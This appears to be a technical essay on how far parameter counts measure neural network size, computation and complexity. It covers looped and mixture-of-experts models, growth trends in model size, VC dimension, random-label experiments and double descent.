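The value of φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of information from one loop to the next. In their formula, the effective parameter count grows without limit as the number of loops increases. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a law in which looping can add only a fixed multiple of the parameters in the loop, however many times the loop runs. The two laws could give similar effective parameter counts for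 a few loops and very different ones for a hundred.

Looping improves reasoning more than these losses suggest. *Looped Transformers* describes a comparison from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) between a looped model and an ordinary one. Both trained on 250 billion tokens and ran 24 layers per token. The looped model had fewer parameters but scored 34.3 on a measure of reasoning, against 29.3 for the ordinary model. It was worse at predicting text, with a loss of about 2.07 against 2.00. One explanation is that many reasoning problems need a long series of steps, which a model can carry out by applying the same parameters repeatedly.

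Stored knowledge doesn't benefit in the same way. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests this with Ouro, a family of looped models, by training looped and ordinary models of the same sizes on invented facts. It uses the loss on the words that state each fact to estimate how much information a model has memorised. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the parameters four times did not let the looped models store more.

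According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters perform as well as standard models with 4 billion and 8 billion. If the figure of 2 bits per parameter also holds for real facts, the smaller Ouro model could store only about a third as much as the 4-billion-parameter model it matches. It also doesn't save computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion.

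Sparse models add parameters with little extra computation, and they gain most in factual knowledge. Looped models add computation without extra parameters, and they gain mainly in reasoning. For both, the total parameter count is a reasonable guide to how much a model can store, but comparing reasoning ability also requires knowing how much computation the model does on each token.

### Untrained parameters and numerical precision

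Some networks leave part of their weights at random starting values and train only the rest. If the hidden layer of the 21-parameter network described earlier stayed random, the network would have only five learnable parameters, all in the output, the same number as a linear model with four inputs. But it could still fit bends, which the linear model cannot. The count of learnable parameters also understates the computation, because the network still computes with the random weights.

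Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. A 16-bit parameter can have up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit parameter only 16, but each counts as one parameter. DeepSeek stores the routed experts of V4 Pro in 4 bits, so these 1.55 trillion parameters take up about 770 gigabytes, not including the scaling factors that the format requires. In 16 bits they would take up 3.1 terabytes. To limit the loss of quality, DeepSeek simulated the lower precision in the later stages of training so that the model could adapt. Because memory use depends on the parameter count multiplied by the precision, an estimate of relative memory use based only on the count can be wrong by a factor of four.

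### Parameters, operations and speed

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) argued in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that parameter count is generally a poor proxy for a model's complexity and hardware needs. They compared the LSTM, which has to process text step by step, with the QRNN, a recurrent network that does most of its computation with convolutions, which graphics chips can apply to many steps at once. With the same settings, an LSTM took 726 milliseconds to train on a batch of text and a QRNN took 233 milliseconds.

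The QRNN was faster than the LSTM but did not always predict text as well. On one small dataset, an LSTM and a QRNN with 13.8 million parameters each had almost the same loss, at 1.175 and 1.187 bits per character, though the QRNN needed six layers and the LSTM three. On a larger and more realistic dataset, a QRNN with 26 million parameters had a loss of 1.336, clearly worse than the 1.29 of an LSTM variant with 27 million. Merity and colleagues suggested that predicting text character by character requires more interaction between neurons from one step to the next than a QRNN allows. The parameter counts therefore did not reflect the difference in speed on the first dataset or the difference in loss on the second.

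*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed that the ranking of models by efficiency can change with how efficiency is measured. In the experiments above, the looped model with 410 million parameters looks more efficient than the ordinary model with 580 million when judged by parameter count, but less efficient when judged by training compute. The ranking also changes for the sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters and the dense one with 6.1 billion, because the dense model has fewer parameters but the sparse one needs less compute.

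Operation counts can mislead too, because they leave out the time a computer spends moving parameters in and out of memory, or waiting for one step to finish before it starts another. Someone choosing a model to run should measure its speed and memory use on the intended hardware. Published comparisons between architectures need to give at least the number of total parameters, active parameters and operations per token for readers to tell whether a model is large, needs a lot of computation to run, or both.

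## Comparing domains and reading growth trends

Parameter counts are hard to compare between domains because each domain favours its own architectures. Vision networks have long relied on convolutions and recommender systems on large lookup tables, while most language models are now Transformers. So the same number of parameters can require a lot of computation in one domain and almost none in another.

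### How often a model uses each parameter

AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has five convolutional layers, which reuse each weight across the whole image, followed by three fully connected layers. The counts below follow from this layout. A multiply-add is one multiplication plus the addition that follows it.

| AlexNet | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Average uses per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
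| Convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 666 million | 285 |
| Fully connected layers | 58.6 million | 59 million | 1 |
| Total | 61.0 million | 724 million | 12 |

AlexNet's convolutional layers hold less than 4% of its weights but do 92% of its arithmetic. The full network performs about 24 operations per parameter for each image, counting multiplications and additions separately, while a dense language model performs about 2 per parameter for each token.

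Epoch AI's 2021 article on the 139 systems lists possible reasons why language models had become so much larger than vision models: language architectures might benefit more from size, vision might be short of training data, vision models might need more compute per parameter, or language researchers might be ahead in experimenting with large models. AlexNet's figures support the compute explanation but don't rule out the others. In the online discussion of the dataset, one participant proposed a version of the data explanation, arguing that vision researchers kept using ImageNet and that a fixed dataset limits how large a network can usefully become.

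Embedding tables are at the opposite extreme. A table with 300 numbers for each of a million words has 300 million parameters, but looking up one word uses only 300 of them. Training adjusts a word's numbers mostly when that word appears, so the numbers for a word that makes up one in ten million tokens get about 100 updates in a billion tokens.

Language models with large vocabularies had many parameters well before the Transformer. The 2021 article gives two examples of systems whose parameter counts grow with the number of words they cover: Hiero, a translation system from 2005, and Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Villalobos and colleagues list a large version of Word2Vec, dated 2014, with around 10 billion parameters. They treat it as an outlier because a word embedding is so unlike most other systems.

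The largest model in the 2021 dataset was a recommender system from Facebook with 12 trillion parameters. Recommender systems predict which posts, products or advertisements a person will respond to, and they typically store a row of numbers for each user and item. At 100 numbers per row, 12 trillion parameters would fill 120 billion rows. Each prediction uses only the few rows for the person and items involved, so the system can do far less arithmetic than its size suggests. If Word2Vec is an outlier for this reason, large recommender systems are too, and anyone fitting a size trend should treat them the same way.

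Game-playing systems had the fewest parameters, fewer even than vision models. The 2021 authors had expected the opposite because playing games seems more complicated. In hindsight, they thought that a model's size depends on how much it gains from extra parameters, and that models in complex domains are more constrained in other ways. Compute is probably one of those constraints.

### AlexNet and AlphaZero

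AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that it had fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. Its network consists mainly of nearly 40 convolutional layers, each with 256 filters of 3 × 3, which comes to about 23 million parameters.

The participants tried to explain the difference. A Go board has 19 × 19 points, so a convolutional layer applies each weight 361 times. One participant put this at 722 operations per parameter, compared with 10 to 15 for AlexNet, and concluded that it explained a factor of 50. But the 722 comes from counting each multiply-add as two operations, while AlexNet's 10 to 15 is right only if each counts as one. Counted the same way, the figures are 361 and 12, or 722 and 24, so the factor is 30.

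Another factor is the length of a game. AlphaZero learns from who wins, so it has to process all of the roughly 200 positions in a game of Go to get one result, whereas AlexNet is given the correct label with every training image. Together, the factors of 50 and 200 explained four orders of magnitude. The participants attributed the fifth mainly to tree search, in which the program runs its network on many possible continuations before it chooses a move.

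The corrected ratio leaves more to explain. If "almost five orders of magnitude" means a factor of about 80,000, compute per parameter differs by a factor of about 200,000, because AlphaZero also has fewer parameters. The factors of 30 and 200 together account for a factor of 6,000, which leaves a factor of about 35 unexplained.

Tree search is large enough to supply the rest. During training, AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times per move. Two things reduce the effect of this:

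- Running a network takes only about a third as much arithmetic as training it on the same input, which lowers the factor to about 270.
- AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, while AlexNet processed 1.3 million images about 90 times each, or 117 million in all. This lowers the factor to about 100.

The result is three times the 35 required, which is fairly close for such rough inputs. The participants also mixed two games in the calculation, combining the number of games they found for chess, which has only 64 squares, with the board size for Go.

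Another participant wondered whether AlphaZero was too small for its compute budget, as models often are when researchers don't plan them with scaling laws. If so, part of the difference comes from a design choice rather than from games as a domain.

### Growth rates

The 2021 article gives an estimate, made by eye, that model size in all domains doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018. For language models after that, it gives a doubling time of 3 to 5 months in one passage and 4 to 8 months in two others. These ranges overlap, but over four years, doubling every 3 months multiplies model size by about 65,000, while doubling every 8 months multiplies it by 64.

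A year later, Villalobos and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 238 models. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of model size that publication date accounts for. The last two rows separate models published since 2018 with fewer than 20 billion parameters from those with more than 70 billion.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
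| 2018–2022, all models | 129 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, smaller models | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, larger models | 27 | no clear trend | 0.00 |

Since 2018, the date has accounted for less than a third of the variation. If the 129 models are spread evenly over the four years, a typical model is above or below the trend line by a factor of about 30. The doubling times are also less certain than they look. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 3.5 to 4.3 months for the 4.2-month figure, but a standard 95% interval calculated from the R² and the number of models would be about 3.3 to 5.7 months. For the 8-month figure, it would be about 6 to 12 months.

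Villalobos and colleagues say that model size has grown ten times faster since 2018 than before. That comparison depends heavily on the starting date. The 39-month doubling time is calculated from 1952 onwards, although 80% of the models date from after 2010. The 2021 estimate of 18 to 24 months starts in 2000, and the 8-month trend for smaller models is only two to three times faster than that.

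The dataset's selection criteria may also exaggerate the acceleration. A paper from 2021 had little time to collect 1,000 citations before the 2022 analysis, so recent models were more likely to qualify by setting a benchmark record. Large models were more likely to set records in language, which could steepen the recent trend even if ordinary models were growing no faster than before.

Before 2018, model size grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 26%, in every domain. After 2018, language models grew fastest, along with a mixed category that includes speech and drawing. Vision models grew at a moderate pace, and the growth of game-playing models slowed.

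### The parameter gap

Villalobos and colleagues divided the recent models at 20 and 70 billion parameters because the dataset had almost none in between. They called this range the parameter gap and tested whether it could have arisen by chance:

1. They fitted a single exponential trend with random scatter to the data.
2. They used it to generate 238 artificial model sizes, with the same publication dates as the real ones.
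3. They measured the widest gap that had at least 10 models on each side.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the results with the real gap.

They put the probability of such a wide gap at around 1 in 100,000. That figure is doubtful, because 10,000 simulations are too few to measure such a small probability directly. The simulation also assumes one steady trend since the 1950s, which contradicts the acceleration they had just found. When they tested language models alone, the probability was 0.02, which is still low, but that test used 71 models, of which only 12 were above the gap.

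At least two models fell within the gap, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic that did not meet the inclusion criteria and a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver.

One possible cause is hardware. Training a model requires much more memory than running it, so a single graphics chip of the time could train only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A machine with 8 or 16 chips could train about 20 billion. For anything larger, developers usually had to split the model across machines, which took a lot of engineering. Once they had done that work, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters may have cost less than going from 20 to 40 billion, so there was little reason to stop just above 20 billion. But the practitioners Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not describe this threshold as a major factor.

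Running a model has a similar limit, since one chip could hold a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for limiting its model to 20 billion.

Villalobos and colleagues thought competition was the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and most developers who wanted to outperform it built models of similar size or larger. Those who built smaller models mostly had other goals, such as generating Arabic or Japanese text. But Word2Vec had also been ten times larger than earlier language models, and no similar gap followed its release.

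They found less support for two other explanations. One was that models above about 50 billion parameters needed specialised supercomputers, but developers had trained most of them on chips anyone could rent. The other was that only rich companies could afford to build models above the gap, but that doesn't explain why those companies built none inside it.

The team expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years. Open-weight models such as OLMo 2 32B and Gemma 4 26B have since filled part of it.

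### The missing jump in 2012 and the jump in 2018

Model size did not jump in 2011–2012. The 2021 paper interprets this as a sign that the deep learning revolution "was not due to an algorithmic improvement" but happened because steadily improving machine learning had overtaken other methods.

This doesn't follow, because a better algorithm need not add parameters. A jump in performance without a jump in size suggests a change in algorithms, data or compute. The smooth trend is evidence only against a sudden increase in model size, and it is weak evidence because the dataset has few models from those years. Testing the explanation would require comparing the error rates of neural networks and competing methods on the same tasks before and after 2012.

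The 2021 article concludes from the jump in language model size between 2016 and 2018 that returns to scale "must have increased". A participant in the discussion instead attributed the jump to a change in the domain of the largest experiments, which moved from vision in 2012–2015 to games in 2015–2019 and then to language, while their compute kept growing smoothly. Game-playing systems have few parameters for the compute they use, so the largest parameter counts stalled for several years and then rose sharply.

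Such a shift could have a large effect. By the figures above, AlphaZero used about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ training operations per parameter, while GPT-3 used about 1.8 × 10¹². A developer who moved the same compute budget from a project like AlphaZero to one like GPT-3 would train a model with about 900 times as many parameters.

The 2022 analysis partly supports this explanation. Growth in model size slowed for game-playing systems as it sped up for language models. Villalobos and colleagues note that earlier work had found training compute accelerating in 2015, three years before model size. They suggest the delay might reflect growing interest in language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

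But a move from games to language would not explain why vision models also grew faster after 2018, or why there was no jump in vision after AlexNet. Developers may also have turned to language because the Transformer had made larger language models worthwhile, in which case returns to scale did increase and caused the shift. The jump therefore probably had more than one cause, and parameter counts alone cannot show how much each contributed.

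### Open-weight models up to late 2026

Leading developers now often withhold parameter counts, so only open-weight models can extend the series with figures that others can check. Almost all the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts architecture.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion |
| Kimi K2 | mid-2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
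| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 or 16 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from the developer's own reports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives K3's total parameter count and reports that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives K3's active count. The older entries rely on secondary sources, with Grok-1's figures taken from *synthetic pretraining tracker* and K2's from AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*. Franzen (2026) reports the Mistral figures in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max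 is close to K3 in size, with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active, according to NVIDIA.

The growth rate again depends on the starting point. Kimi K3 has about nine times as many parameters as Grok-1, released 28 months earlier, so parameter count doubled about every nine months between them. But the largest models in the 2022 regressions already had about 2 trillion parameters. K3 has only 40% more than that four years later, a doubling time of about eight years.

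If the largest models had kept doubling every 4.2 months from 2 trillion parameters in mid-2022, they would have reached about 5.5 quadrillion by mid-2026. Doubling every 8 months would have taken them to about 130 trillion. The open-weight series is far below both projections, though developers may have larger models whose size they withhold. Villalobos and colleagues noticed that the models above the gap were not growing and expected the overall trend to slow. For open-weight models, this forecast was more accurate than extending either trend. Kimi K3 is less than a quarter the size of Facebook's 2021 recommender system.

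The largest models have become smaller when measured by active parameters. MT-NLG, a dense 2021 model with 530 billion parameters, used about five times as many parameters per token as Kimi K3.

News coverage still treats parameter count as a sign of capability. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, calls parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". Kimi K3.1 Pro, released later in the year, adds further training to K3 but no parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3, an improvement that a chart of parameter counts would not show.

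The other was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report, rates its base model as comparable to V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming, with a third of the total parameters. That fraction leaves out the 196 billion parameters in Flash's lookup tables. Including them brings the total to 748 billion, nearly half of V4 Pro's. Like the rows of an embedding table, these parameters add a lot to the count but little to the computation. The active count also varies, from 8 billion when the model processes a prompt to 16 billion when it generates an answer. Anyone adding the model to the series would have to choose one of two totals and one of two active counts.

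## Testing the count as a measure of complexity

The 2021 authors also used parameter count as a proxy for model complexity. Complexity can mean either what a type of model could fit, called its capacity, or what a trained model has fitted. Two copies of a network have the same count even if one has learned a simple rule and the other has memorised a list of exceptions. The count can therefore measure only capacity, unless the fitted pattern depends closely on capacity, as it does in ordinary linear regression.

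### Degrees of freedom

A linear regression can have many inputs, or features, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared training errors. Suppose the outputs are pure noise with variance σ². The squares of n outputs then add up to nσ² on average, but after fitting p parameters the squared errors add up to only (n − p)σ² on average. Each parameter removes one data point's worth of noise, so statisticians say it uses one degree of freedom. If the fuel economy figures for the seven cars in the first example were noise, a line with two parameters would still remove two sevenths of the squared error on average. A polynomial with seven parameters would pass through all seven points and remove all of it.

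Fitting noise makes predictions on new data worse. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact increase in error for features that follow independent normal distributions. With p parameters and n data points, as long as p is at most n − 2, the expected squared error is the error due to noise and missing features, multiplied by 1 + p/(n − p − 1). With 40 data points, this factor is 1.34 for 10 parameters, 2.05 for 20 and 4.33 for 30. It depends only on p and n, whatever the features represent.

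Several classical methods of choosing between models therefore penalise the count. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) lists Akaike's 1974 criterion among those that balance training error against complexity. For least squares, the criterion is n × ln(loss) + 2k, where k is the number of parameters and a lower value is better. The line through the seven cars has a loss of 1.56. Adding a third parameter, for the square of the car's weight, would turn the line into a curve and add 2 to the penalty. The criterion would favour the curve only if it reduced the loss by more than 25%, to below 1.17. Statisticians use a stricter version for samples this small.

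Counting parameters works here because the analyst chooses the features in advance, has more data points than parameters and doesn't restrict the size of the weights. Someone who tries a hundred features and keeps the best two fits more noise than someone who chose two in advance, even though both models have the same number of parameters.

### VC dimension

The standard measure of capacity for models that sort inputs into two classes is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A type of classifier shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points positive or negative, some choice of parameter values produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the classifier can shatter, even if it can't shatter every set of that size.

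A straight line that divides a plane into a positive and a negative side has three parameters, two weights and a bias. It can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle. No set of four points allows all 16. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3, the same as the number of parameters, and the two numbers also match for linear classifiers with more inputs.

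In neural networks, VC dimension matches the parameter count less closely. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in 2017 that a network with W weights, L layers and neurons that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W × L × log W. They also constructed networks that reach a constant times W × L × log(W/L). For a fixed depth, capacity can therefore grow slightly faster than the number of weights. But these limits are roughly ten times higher for a network with 20 layers than for one with 2 layers and the same number of weights. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the 21-parameter network described earlier has a VC dimension of only 4, because it can fit only what a linear model with three inputs can.

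VC dimension became important because it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With high probability, the gap between training and test error is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. The formula guarantees nothing when d is larger than n, as it is for many successful networks.

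### A classifier with one parameter and unlimited capacity

A model can have infinite VC dimension with a single parameter. The classifier sign(sin(ωx)) labels a number x positive if sin(ωx) is above zero and negative if it is below. Four values of ω produce all four labellings of the points 0.1 and 0.01:

| ω | Label of 0.1 | Label of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| π | + | + |
| 11π | − | + |
| 101π | + | − |
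| 111π | − | − |

The same method works for any number of points. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, down to 10⁻ᵐ. Let bᵢ be 1 if point i should be negative and 0 if it should be positive, and set

ω = π × (1 + 10b₁ + 100b₂ + … + 10ᵐbₘ)

The formula works because, when ω is multiplied by the j-th point, 10⁻ʲ, only bⱼ determines the sign of the sine. The terms after bⱼ become multiples of 10π, which are full turns of the sine wave and don't change its value. The term with bⱼ becomes either 0 or π, and adding π flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to a positive amount smaller than 0.12π, too little to flip it again. For the labels −, +, −, the formula gives ω = 1,011π.

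The parameter stores the labels in its decimal digits, one for each point, so shattering larger sets requires more digits. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, enough for about seven points. Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* that a model with finite-precision weights can represent only finitely many functions. Shattering m points takes 2ᵐ different functions, so N parameters of b bits each can shatter at most b × N points, regardless of the model's formula. On real computers, the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter is therefore an upper limit on capacity, though actual capacity may be far lower. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention models that use only the sum of their parameters. A model that multiplies its input by the sum of a thousand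 parameters can do no more than a model that multiplies it by a single parameter.

### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett argued in 1998 that the size of a network's weights matters more than their number. According to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), he proved this for the fat-shattering dimension, a variant of VC dimension that requires the model to produce each label by a clear margin. His limit on this dimension depends on the sum of the absolute values of the weights at each neuron, not on the number of neurons.

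Small weights limit capacity because they make the output change slowly as the input changes. A network with small weights can't give two nearly identical inputs opposite labels by a clear margin, however many neurons it has. Similarly, if the sine classifier's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, capping ω limits how often the wave can change sign, so the classifier can shatter only a limited number of points.

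Bartlett's result covers networks whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not apply to ReLU networks. They also found that small weights don't reliably indicate good predictions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they fitted the training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights and got a test error of 1.2%. When they processed the images with a standard filter before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, although the overall size of the weights (the square root of their summed squares) rose from about 220 to 390.

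### Networks that fit random labels

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether measures of capacity could explain why large networks generalize. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and trained the same architectures on the same images with randomly assigned labels. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The results below are for training without weight decay, altered copies of the images or other explicit methods of discouraging memorization.

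| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

With random labels, every network's test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy therefore rose from 14 percentage points with real labels to 90 with random ones, even though its parameter count, architecture and training settings were the same.

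This rules out any explanation of the small gap that depends only on those things. Parameter count and VC dimension are the same for both sets of labels, so neither can account for the difference. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can fit random labels, can't account for it either, since these networks fit such labels almost perfectly. The experiment also shows that explicit methods against memorisation aren't essential. Using two of them, weight decay and randomly cropped images, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

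Zhang and colleagues' results do not rule out measures that take the trained weights or the data into account, or show that parameter count is useless for judging capacity. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. Their cropped images have 2,352 inputs, so about 102,000 weights would be enough for the 50,000 training images. All four networks they tested have more than ten times as many, and all four could memorize almost all the training labels. The count was a good guide to what the networks could fit, but not to how well they generalized. The largest network was 33 percentage points less accurate on real test images than Inception, which has 5% fewer parameters.

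The 2021 article's description of a sudden rise in "model complexity" is therefore plausible if "complexity" means the capacity of language models with similar architectures. Parameter counts alone can't show whether the patterns those models learned became more complex at the same rate.

### Double descent

The classical account predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows, because a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that this describes only part of the curve. They fitted linear models to random features computed from 10,000 MNIST images. As the number of features approached 10,000, test error rose until the model had no predictive ability. With more than 10,000 features, the error fell again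 and eventually dropped below the lowest point of the U, a pattern they called double descent.

The 2019 formula of Belkin and colleagues gives such a curve exactly. In their example, the output depends on 100 features plus a little noise, and an analyst with 40 data points uses a random subset of the features.

| Features used | Expected squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
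| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 3.04 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The initial descent is missing here, because a few random features add more error than they remove. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. With 40 features and 40 data points, only one set of weights gives a perfect fit, and it often combines huge positive and negative weights to match the noise. A slightly different sample would give very different weights.

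With more features than data points, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest overall size. Each added feature gives it more sets to choose from. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten data points. When they increased the number of random features from 40 to 4,000, the overall size of the weights fell from about 695 to about 159 and the curve became visibly smoother, so the model with more parameters produced a simpler function.

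The second descent therefore depends on how the method chooses among perfect fits. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) tests this with 3,000 MNIST images by choosing the weights closest to a random point instead of those closest to zero. The further that point was from zero, the worse the large models performed, until they behaved much as the classical account predicts.

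The effect of parameter count on error also depends on the order in which the analyst adds parameters. Suppose the 100 features in the example differ in importance, with the j-th contributing in proportion to 1/j², and the analyst adds the most important first. By the same formula, the error is then lowest with 14 features, at about 0.12, compared with 0.67 with all 100. An analyst who knows which features matter should still prefer a small model.

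Noise affects the height of the peak. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images showed no peak with correct labels, but a clear one when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network showed a peak even without added errors. Restricting the size of the weights or stopping training early can remove the peak.

The parameter count at which test error peaks also varies. For a network with several outputs, Belkin and colleagues expect the peak where the parameter count equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. In their experiment with 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, this meant 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. They estimated that ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters for a perfect fit. But the Inception V3 network that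 Zhang and colleagues trained has only about 24 million, and it learned 95% of a full set of random ImageNet labels. These findings are compatible because the billion-parameter estimate is for matching an exact target value for every class, while correct classification only requires the right class to have the highest score.

In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), the test error of an electronic network peaked at 32 parameters for five data points, or 6.4 per data point. The paper suggests that the network behaved as if it had only two or three parameters.

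Most large language models are far from this threshold. A model trained once through its data, with 20 or more tokens per parameter, has many more examples than it could fit perfectly. The fall in loss with size described earlier is therefore not the second descent.

### Large comparisons of complexity measures

If parameter count doesn't predict generalization, another measure might. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 candidates on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The networks differed in seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training), weight decay and the training algorithm. The researchers trained each network until its training loss reached the same threshold, so that differences in the gap between training and test error didn't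 simply reflect unfinished training.

A good measure should rank the networks in the same order as their gaps. Jiang and colleagues scored each ranking from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for the correct order. They also calculated a score for each of the seven settings by comparing networks that differed only in that setting, then averaged the seven scores. The average makes it easier to spot measures that track only one setting. For example, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36 on the overall ranking but only 0.11 on the average.

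Changing the batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay or training algorithm leaves the parameter count unchanged, so the count can't predict the effect of any of these five, and its average could not exceed 2/7, or 0.29. It did much worse. Its correlation with the gap was negative, so networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what a measure of harmful complexity should show.

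Many measures based on the size of the weights also had negative correlations. Sharpness measures, which capture how much the training loss rises after a slight change to the trained weights, did best overall.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applies a stricter test. A measure must predict whether a change in settings will widen or narrow the generalization gap, and it is judged by its worst result across many situations. By this standard, no measure beat a coin flip, and each one failed completely in at least one situation. Most measures worked well when the amount of training data changed, but all did poorly when width or depth changed, the two settings that alter the parameter count. Replacing the count with another single number would therefore not have made comparisons between networks of different shapes reliable.

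### The argument over whether these effects are mysterious

Researchers still disagree about whether these results require a new theory. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that they do not, and that the results seem strange mainly because people measure complexity by parameter count. In his view, a model can safely have very large capacity if its training favours simple solutions over complicated ones that fit equally well.

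Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as a constant term of the same size, so the model uses high powers only when the data require them. In tests on three kinds of data, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data. Like the networks in the random-label experiment, a 150th-order version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave sensible curves for structured data. He also used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can be derived from a network with infinitely many neurons, to reproduce the results for partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

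In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace double descent to experiments with linear models in 1989. They add that some methods, such as linear support vector machines, may not show it.

Other recent work emphasizes the break with earlier theory. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) presents double descent as a challenge to the classical understanding of complexity, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls it a "striking departure" from the classical picture. Part of the disagreement is over what "classical" means. Classical theory divides expected error into bias, which comes from a model's inability to represent the true pattern, and variance, which comes from its sensitivity to the particular training sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that double descent is consistent with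 this division, because variance can rise sharply near the threshold and then fall. Double descent contradicts the further assumption that variance always rises with the number of parameters.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) calls for revised theories, but its experiments support this only weakly. The paper reports a double descent peak on CIFAR-10 at 152,082 parameters, near the interpolation threshold. However, the network of that size classified only 45.8% of its training images correctly, so it was far from a perfect fit. Its test accuracy also varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs failed to train. On MNIST, where the larger networks fit all 10,000 training images, there was no peak, and test accuracy rose from 89.7% with 6,514 parameters to 96.9% with 932,362.

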